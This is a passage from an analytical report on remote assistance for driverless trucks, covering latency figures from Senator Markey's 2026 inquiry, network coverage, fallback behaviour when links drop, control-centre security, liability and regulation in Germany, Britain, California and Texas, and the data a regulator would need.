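| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | 300 ms | No figure |
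| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | No figure |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | 500 ms | No figure |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 380 ms | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure | – | No figure |

Most of these round trips take at least 300 milliseconds, which would be alarming if the staff were driving. Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows its staff to steer a vehicle themselves, and it gave no figure for its delay. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

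The figures are also hard to compare. A company that counts only network delay will report a much lower number than one that includes delay from the camera and screen. Waymo's figures are medians, although Markey's office calls them averages, so half of all messages take longer, possibly much longer.

Senator Markey asked how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from the person's answer until the vehicle acts. Waymo replied that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", most of which must be spent on assigning the request and thinking about it. Aurora answered that its trucks should remain safe even if nobody responds. If that is true, Aurora doesn't need a strict limit on latency, but that doesn't justify withholding the times Markey asked for.

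The extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines became part of the dispute over Waymo's overseas staff. Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the route through the network, noting that its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the overseas figure disproves this. Both are partly right. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres from the Philippines to the western United States, so distance probably explains more than half of the difference. However, 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds.

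An extra tenth of a second of connection delay makes no difference when a truck is waiting on the shoulder. At 65 mph, a truck travels 2.9 metres in that time, but it travels 145 metres if the operator takes five seconds to answer. How old the answer is when it reaches the truck therefore matters more than the speed of the link. May Mobility's system already does not carry out commands that have expired.

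### Coverage on a long route

A driverless truck's connection changes all the time, because the truck may cross hundreds of miles of country where masts are far apart, while a robotaxi stays within a city that several mobile networks cover well.

Neumeier and colleagues measured mobile networks over about 5,200 kilometres of driving in Germany. They found that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the connection varied too much to rely on everywhere. Weak signals seemed to cause problems, as did switching to a different generation of network when moving between masts. The vehicle's speed seemed to make no difference. Networks have improved since those measurements, which date from 2019 or earlier, but long delays still occur. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an average delay of 82 milliseconds over 4G in tests on American city streets, and delays of up to 358 milliseconds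 in the United States from a 2025 OECD study.

Networks also get crowded, often just when a truck needs to send video. When a crash closes an interstate, for example, hundreds of people stopped ahead of the truck use their phones at once. The truck then has to compress its video more heavily or send it late. An operator who only has to recognise an object can wait a few seconds for a sharp still image, but a remote driver can't.

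A slow connection is a bigger problem in bad weather, because a clear picture then requires more data. In an online survey, Neumeier asked people to rate compressed video clips of ten traffic scenes and say whether they would trust themselves to drive with that picture. Between 0.28 and 0.83 megabits per second was enough for eight of the scenes, but no version of the other two, both in rain and poor light, was good enough. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put average 4G capacity at 3 to 8 megabits per second, and a truck needs several cameras. The truck's software is also more likely to need help on a rainy night.

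Some places have no signal at all. A hypothetical three-mile gap in coverage on the 219-mile route between Dallas and Houston would take up 1.4 percent of the route. If the 200 trucks in the staffing example sent 960 requests a day, spread evenly along the road, about 13 would come from inside the gap and reach nobody.

A company can deal with this in several ways:

- **Choosing the roads in advance.** Neumeier proposes a list of roads where measurements have shown that the network is good enough. This suits trucks, which drive the same routes every night and can measure the signal as they go. But a list can't predict a crowded network after a crash.
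- **Using several mobile carriers.** If each of two carriers has no signal on 2 percent of the route and their gaps are unrelated, a truck with both loses contact on only 0.04 percent. Real gaps overlap, because carriers share masts and the same hills block them all, so the benefit would be smaller.
- **Adding a satellite link.** Satellites reach places without masts, but bridges, tunnels and trees block the signal. A signal relayed by a satellite in a high, fixed orbit also needs about 240 milliseconds one way, which is acceptable for advice and poor for steering. Low-orbit satellites avoid most of this delay.
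- **Sending spare data.** *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) proposes coding the data so that the receiver can rebuild lost pieces without waiting for the vehicle to send them again. This smooths over brief losses but uses more capacity, and does nothing in a gap.
- **Building a private network.** The 40-tonne truck that Li and colleagues studied in north-east England used 5G spectrum that the British regulator licenses for shared use. A private network is realistic around a factory or depot, where remote driving is most useful, but not along 219 miles of interstate.

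At a national border, a truck has to switch from one country's carrier to another's, and an ordinary roaming connection may drop during the switch. Carriers on both sides can arrange to hand the connection over directly, but that requires agreements between companies that may be competitors. Planners know where the border is, so they can avoid booking a remote driver for those few miles, and a truck that has to stop for customs can reconnect while it waits.

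### When the link drops

A truck that needs no help can often keep driving without a connection, but the companies' replies to Senator Markey suggest that their rules differ. Nuro's vehicles stop automatically after a total loss of connection, and Motional also brings its cars to a safe state, "out of an abundance of caution". Zoox says its robotaxi can operate fully without a link, and Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

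Stopping promptly when the connection drops is sensible in a city with good coverage, where a lost link suggests that something is wrong. On a rural interstate, trucks following the same rule would stop in places where nobody can contact them. A company that also requires permission before a stopped truck moves again, as Kodiak does, would have to send someone to each one. It seems better for a truck to keep driving through coverage gaps marked on its map, and to pull over only if it needs help or the connection doesn't return where expected.

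If the link fails while an operator is considering a request, the truck can respond as it would to any unanswered request. A failure just after the operator answers is harder to handle. Suppose the operator has approved a path over the shoulder around a crash, and the link fails when the truck is halfway onto the shoulder. Stopping there would block both the lane and the shoulder, so the truck should finish the manoeuvre as long as its own sensors detect no obstacles in the path.

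The operator also has to notice the failure. A frozen picture of an empty road looks just like a live one, so the screen should show the image's age and go blank when the image is too old.

Losing the link is much more dangerous when a person is driving the truck remotely, because the truck suddenly has no driver. The truck's software first has to determine whether the connection has failed. If the truck brakes at every brief interruption, it will stop abruptly many times a day, but if it waits too long, it keeps moving with nobody in control. A truck that waits half a second and then brakes firmly stops in about 5.5 metres from 10 mph. From 65 mph it needs 155 metres, and for the first 14.5 metres it still follows the last steering command, even if the road has begun to bend.

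If the connection fails, the automated driving system could take over, but it may only be able to stop, since the operator was probably driving because that system couldn't handle the situation. Tesla reduces the risk by letting staff start driving only when the car is stationary, and by checking the quality of the connection and the condition of the car before accepting any command. The link can still fail later, but at 10 mph or less the car can stop almost at once.

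### Stopping without a shoulder

All these fallbacks end with the truck stopped, and a heavy truck fits in few places. A car can pull into a gap beside a barrier or turn into a side street, but a 75-foot truck needs a firm, wide shoulder and room to slow down before reaching it. Bridges often have no such shoulder. In a work zone, concrete barriers may line both sides for miles, and a crew may have turned the shoulder into a traffic lane since the truck's map was made.

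A truck that can still drive should continue to the next exit or wide shoulder, so it must know where that is before it loses the connection. This is harder for a truck that has asked for help because it can't find a safe path. Markey's office points out that pulling over without guidance assumes the vehicle is able to do so. If confusing lane markings made the truck ask for help, they might also keep it from finding a way to the shoulder, in which case it will stop in its lane.

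Waymo has built a tool for a milder version of this problem. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Latency is not a problem at this speed, because a car moves only about 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A similar tool for trucks would still need a connection, and it would have to allow for the trailer, which cuts across the inside of a turn and may still be in the lane after the cab has left it.

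A failure at the control centre or at a carrier can cut off many trucks at once, and any mass stop causes queues. If one of Waymo's four sites fails, Waymo automatically moves its work to another. Zoox can also transfer sessions between centres, for example during a fire drill. Aurora could presumably do the same between its two centres, though Interiano mentions only "failover planning" for network disruptions.

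### Securing the control centre

Someone who gains access to a control centre might be able to reach the whole fleet, which makes the centre a more attractive target than any single truck.

The usual protections start with verifying who is at each end of the connection. Waymo, Tesla, May Mobility and Zoox told Markey that they encrypt the connection and require more than a password to log in. Limiting each person's access matters just as much, because a legitimate employee can also misuse it or be tricked. Tesla's staff can connect to a car only when the system assigns them a request. Waymo's agents can't access the system that restricts them to the functions they have qualified for.

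The strongest protection is a truck that can't carry out a dangerous command. Aurora's ban on remote driving, for example, also prevents an intruder from driving a truck into a building. A company that allows remote driving gives up part of this protection, but it would keep some if the truck itself enforced a low speed limit.

An intruder who can't steer a truck could still send it false answers. The school bus case in Austin showed that a vehicle may act on a wrong answer when it can't check the facts, and a deliberate lie could have the same effect. Commands that affect many trucks at once, such as a shared map update, need the most care because a false one could stop them all in their lanes. Requiring a second person to approve these commands, and applying them to a few trucks first, would add a few minutes but limit the damage.

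## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

If a driverless truck follows a remote operator's advice and injures someone, the company behind the truck should be held responsible. Most of the laws described here roughly support this, though few do so explicitly. Whether the law counts remote operators as driving mainly determines what licence they need, how long they may work and where they may sit. The companies insist that an operator who only gives advice is not driving.

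### Does advice count as driving?

Nuro told Senator Markey that its software is "the only driver and operator of the vehicle at all times" in driverless mode. Motional wrote that its system cannot hand driving authority to a remote person. Interiano compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, and cites a 2023 best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora says it led the effort to write the document's definitions, so the industry helped define the distinction between advice and driving that it now relies on, although SAE International had made much the same distinction two years earlier.

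The comparison with dispatchers has the same weakness as the one with air traffic controllers, because nobody is in the truck to judge the advice.

Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the test should be whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, rather than whether the operator has a steering wheel. An assistant may have to decide when to pull out at a crowded junction, what a hand signal means, whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether a vehicle can safely move after a crash. He cites a Waymo car that drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it the wrong command. A moped rider who had a green light fell, presumably while reacting to the car, though no injuries were reported. The school bus case in Austin is similar.

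Koopman suspects that companies have a commercial motive for giving assistants no official role in safety. A company could then hire the cheapest people available anywhere, and perhaps one day replace them with a chatbot. The companies that replied to Markey describe much higher standards, including weeks of training, drug tests and regular audits, but Koopman argues that competition may weaken these standards if no law requires them.

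### A worker in the closed lane

Suppose a truck on its way to Houston reaches a work zone at one in the morning. Cones close the right lane, but there is a gap in them, and the truck can't tell whether the lane has reopened. An assistant looks at the video and approves a path through the gap. The truck drives in at 20 mph and hits a worker.

The companies' account fits well if the worker was standing in plain view on the approved path. The remote assistant chose the path, but the software still had to brake for anyone on it and failed to do so.

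But suppose the worker stepped out from behind a parked roller half a second before the impact, so nobody could have stopped in time. The mistake was entering a closed lane, and a person made it. The software was still driving, but that does little to explain why the worker got hurt. In this case, Koopman is clearly right that the assistant had a part in safety.

A remote assistant who gives bad advice isn't necessarily to blame, because they may have had a dark picture, no sound and a manager who measures how fast they answer. Koopman warns against making remote staff a "moral crumple zone", a term for people whose main function is to absorb the blame when a machine fails. He would make the manufacturer of the driving system liable for any negligent driving while the system is engaged, including driving that follows bad advice.

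The companies' own argument supports almost the same conclusion. If the software is always the driver, the company that makes it should pay when the driving injures someone. The companies don't go that far in their letters to Markey. They describe the responsibilities of the system, which can't pay damages.

Koopman also wants a qualified human to take over the driving completely whenever the system can't cope. This requirement is much harder to apply to trucks because, as he concedes, remote driving will often be infeasible. The human would then have to ride in the cab, which removes most of the saving. But a legislature could adopt his rule on liability without this requirement.

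Koopman also claims that in some states nobody would answer for a death. Oklahoma, for example, treats the automated driving system itself as responsible for breaking traffic rules, and an assistant in another country may be out of legal reach. This is probably too strong as a claim about damages, because the worker's family could still sue the trucking company, the developer or whoever employed the assistant. However, they would need expert witnesses, and possibly years, to prove a defect in the driving software, whereas a photograph could prove that the truck entered a closed lane. Koopman proposes giving the system the same duty of care as a human driver and holding the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The family's case would then depend on what the truck did, which seems much fairer to them.

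He adds that a company should not escape responsibility by hiring assistants through a contractor. Waymo, for example, oversees its agents in the Philippines partly through what it calls vendor partners.

### Germany and Britain

Germany has separate rules for people who drive vehicles remotely and people who supervise vehicles that drive themselves. The rules for remote driving are in an ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), which covers goods vehicles as well as cars. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030.

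The ordinance makes the remote operator the legal driver for as long as they control the vehicle or ought to be controlling it. An operator who gives up control too early during a handoff, leaving no one in control of the truck, is therefore still its legal driver. The vehicle's insurance must also cover the remote operator's liability.

Remote drivers must be at least 21 and have held a European Union, European Economic Area or Swiss licence for the class of vehicle they drive for three consecutive years. More than three penalty points disqualify them. Their training must cover latency, motion sickness and how to take and return control. Both the driver and the workstation must be in Germany, and the vehicle may only operate in an area the authorities have approved. If the total delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver has to slow down, for example from 80 to 64 km/h at a delay of 0.25 seconds.

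Two of the conditions would change how a truck company runs its control centre. Remote drivers may not carry dangerous goods, which excludes fuel tankers. They must also be employees of the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it. A haulier therefore can't hire remote drivers from a specialist firm. Two hauliers can share reserve drivers for an ice storm only if each driver has an employment contract with both.

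Germany's act on autonomous driving took effect on 28 July 2021, and detailed rules followed on 1 July 2022, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). These laws created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the system off. The supervisor needs technical qualifications but doesn't count as the driver. A German technical supervisor who approved the path through the cones in the work zone would be doing much the same job as Aurora's specialists. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries regardless of fault, so the worker could get compensation from the keeper's insurer without proving whose mistake it was.

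Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It makes an authorised company, usually the developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator responsible for journeys where nobody on board can take over. It also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act leaves most of the detail, including what remote staff must know and where they may work, to secondary rules, and the government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

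One definition in the British act could cause problems for remote oversight. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is watching it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. A truck might therefore fall outside the definition while a remote operator monitors it through a work zone, ready to take control. It would be perverse for the law to discourage close monitoring on difficult segments, which is probably good for safety.

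### California, Texas and the federal rules

California did not allow driverless vehicles of more than about 10,000 pounds on its roads until its new rules of 28 April 2026, which are summarised in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A developer of heavy trucks must cover 500,000 test miles with a driver on board, then another 500,000 without one, before it can get a permit for commercial deployment. At least 100,000 miles of each must be in California. Driverless trucks still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, or do household removals.

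California's rules define a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the driving in real time. Because of the words "part or all", people who steer remotely within limits set by the software, as they do at Kodiak, would almost certainly count as remote drivers, even if the software could overrule them.

Remote assistants and remote drivers both need a valid driving licence. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepts foreign licences, so under its rules Waymo would have won the dispute over its staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers appear to face stricter conditions, including three years with a licence and no negligent-operator points. Those who drive heavy trucks must also obey truckers' hours-of-service rules, which allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period on duty.

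Heavy Duty Trucking reported that an earlier, stricter proposal would have applied any relevant commercial licensing and working-hours rules to remote assistants too. The Assembly's account of the final version mentions the hours rules only for remote drivers. The difference in hours may be small for Aurora, because its specialists work 12-hour shifts and an hour of breaks would reduce their screen time to 11 hours. Requiring commercial licences would affect Aurora more, since it requires only an ordinary licence for most of its specialists.

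Police in California can now give the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves it with the vehicle's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no set penalty. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on companies to hand over their own notices. The DMV's other new powers are more useful. It can cut the size of a fleet, its hours or its area, or require a person on board. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate with Cruise to get the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

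Texas matters most to driverless trucks in 2026 because so many of them run there, and it has far fewer requirements for remote staff. Since May 2026 a company has needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must certify, among other things, that the vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and it must give the authorities a plan for police and fire crews. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when the state decides whether a vehicle has broken a traffic law. In the work-zone case, Texas would therefore hold that owner, not the assistant, responsible for any traffic violation. This is close to what Koopman wants, but the law does not settle who pays damages.

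Federal trucking rules on commercial licences and working hours apply to people who drive. That plausibly includes someone who steers a heavy truck from a desk, but not someone who only advises a truck. Kodiak's remote drivers hold commercial licences. In 2023 FMCSA, the federal trucking regulator, asked the industry whether rules on hours, drug testing and medical fitness should extend to remote assistants, which suggests the rules did not already cover them. Koopman says anyone who operates a heavy truck remotely in any way should have a commercial licence.

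| Rules | In force | Who answers for the driving | Remote staff | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, remote driving | December 2025 to November 2030 | The remote driver; the keeper is also liable for injuries | In Germany, 21 or over, licensed for the class, employed by the keeper | One at a time |
| Germany, technical supervision | July 2021, with detailed rules from July 2022 | The keeper | Technical qualifications | No fixed limit |
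| Britain | Act passed May 2024, full system planned for 2027 | The authorised company and the licensed operator | Left mostly to secondary rules | No limit in the act |
| California | April 2026 | The manufacturer receives police notices | Valid licence, foreign ones included; hours rules for remote drivers of heavy trucks | No limit in the Assembly's summary |
| Texas | May 2026 | The owner of the driving system, for traffic violations | No specific licence | No limit |
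| US federal trucking rules | Existing rules for drivers | The trucking company and any driver | Commercial licence and hours limits for those who drive | No limit |

### Should the law set a ratio?

As of 2024, researchers had found no jurisdiction that required one operator for each vehicle. Germany now has such a rule for remote driving. A person may drive several vehicles in turn, as Starsky once planned, but only one at a time. Neither the German rule nor any other in the table limits how many vehicles one person may advise.

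That is probably wise. In the earlier staffing example, one seat could serve from 6 to 29 trucks, depending on how often they requested help. A legal limit of 20 trucks per person would allow dangerous understaffing in fleets that need help often and force others to pay for people they don't need.

A limit on waiting time would work better. California already has one for calls from emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer these within 30 seconds, using staff who know what is happening around the vehicle. Waymo's hotline fell far short of that during the San Francisco power cut. A regulator could set a similar limit for requests from trucks. In the 200-truck example, with ten operators on duty, about one request in 190 would wait longer than 30 seconds. If requests doubled and the company hired nobody, about one in three would. The regulator would notice the problem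 without having to know the correct ratio in advance. It could then use a power like California's to shrink the fleet until the waits came down. The standard should probably be stricter for a truck in a live lane than for one on a wide shoulder.

Germany's rules for remote driving are vaguer. The keeper must name its remote drivers when it applies for an operating area, and the authority must be satisfied that there are enough of them.

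### What seven companies kept from a senator

Markey's inquiry produced the fullest public account of remote assistance in the United States. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied by 26 March, but none disclosed the figure he most wanted, which was how often its staff help its vehicles.

They gave several reasons:

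- Waymo and Tesla called the information a trade secret. Waymo said that the request rate would show competitors, including foreign ones, how its engineering was progressing, and that a letter to a senator had no legal protection against publication.
- May Mobility said its rate changes constantly, and that companies count such things differently, so a comparison could mislead.
- Nuro warned that the details Markey wanted could expose security weaknesses or compromise privacy.
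- Aurora called the details of its remote operations sensitive and offered a private briefing. It had already briefed Markey's staff in October 2025.

Request rates can be hard to compare. Waymo's cars sometimes request advice even when they can go on without it, so a high rate may reflect caution. This is a reason for a regulator to define what counts as a request and make every company use that definition, but it doesn't justify keeping the rates secret. Security is a much weaker reason for secrecy, because nobody could learn how to break into a truck from how often it requests help. Trade secrets deserve some protection, but a company could give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

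Some of the secrecy is unconvincing. Waymo says it can't reveal its operator-to-vehicle ratios, but the same letter gives both the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. The companies also differed in how they answered the question about past accidents. Motional said remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to the crash reports they file with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, and Waymo declined to answer in its letter.

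A Level 4 truck can request remote advice and remain Level 4, so the frequency of requests is a better guide to staffing than to autonomy. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, however, treats frequent help as a sign that the vehicles are less autonomous than the companies claim.

On 31 March 2026, the day he published the report, Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate remote assistance across the industry. His letter is more measured than the report, and in it he grants that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may make the vehicles safer. In a press release the same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill on where remote operators work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report.

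NHTSA's demands in July 2026 concerned first responders, a narrower subject than Markey's. The two subjects overlap because police and firefighters often reach a company through its remote staff.

In January, Markey had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report their miles, unplanned stops and injuries to people (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A California bill proposed civil penalties for breaking new rules on remote assistants and drivers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). A draft bill in Congress would instead stop states from regulating automated vehicles whose makers have filed a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) with NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive. If such a law covered heavy trucks, many of California's current requirements could no longer apply, and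 there would be no federal standard for remote staff to replace them.

### What a regulator would need to see

California's new reports come closest to what a regulator needs, but they leave out ordinary remote assistance. Companies no longer have to report disengagements, which researchers used to estimate staffing. Instead, they report "immobilizations", which are stops in an active traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the vehicle, drives it from the scene or drives it remotely. Each report gives the length of the stop, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew and whether other vehicles of the same make got stuck at the same time, which should help reveal surges.

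This definition excludes a truck that stands in a lane for 20 minutes until an assistant advises it, as well as one that waits on the shoulder. Most of the long stops during the San Francisco power cut would presumably go unreported, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The definition also makes a company that uses remote driving look worse than one that relies on advice, even if both leave trucks in the road for the same length of time.

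To judge a fleet of driverless trucks, a regulator would need at least the following:

1. The miles and hours that trucks drive with nobody on board, by type of road, and the number on the road in each hour. Without these, a count of requests means very little.
2. Every request for help, with its time, place and reason, and whether the truck was moving, in a lane or on a shoulder.
3. How long each truck waited, what the operator answered and whether the software followed, changed or rejected the answer.
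4. The number of operators on duty in each hour, not counting those on a break.
5. Which person answered, where they were, what they had qualified for and how long they had been at work.
6. Every unplanned stop, including those that ended with advice, and how long police and fire crews waited for an answer.
7. The share of answers that were wrong, based on an independent check of a random sample. Counting only the errors that led to a crash would miss nearly all of them.
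8. Cases in which a truck should have requested help but didn't. These leave no request in the log, so someone has to look for them in crashes, hard braking and calls from the public.
9. The pictures and sound that the operator had when they answered, at least for crashes and near misses.

Most of this already exists. Aurora records each session and links it to the specialist's user identity. Waymo logs every interaction, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. When a session ends, May Mobility deletes the raw data it streamed to the assistant, but it records the assistants' screens. The main work left would be agreeing on definitions and paying someone independent to check the samples.

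The public needs less information than the regulator does. Yearly figures for requests for help per thousand miles, waiting times and wrong answers would let outsiders compare companies without revealing how their software works.

An injured person needs the record of their own accident. German law on remote driving already requires the vehicle's keeper to store data from each drive and give it to anyone who needs it to pursue a claim after an accident. If the worker at the closed lane had such a right in Texas, their lawyer could see whether the roller was visible on the assistant's screen and how long the assistant looked at it.
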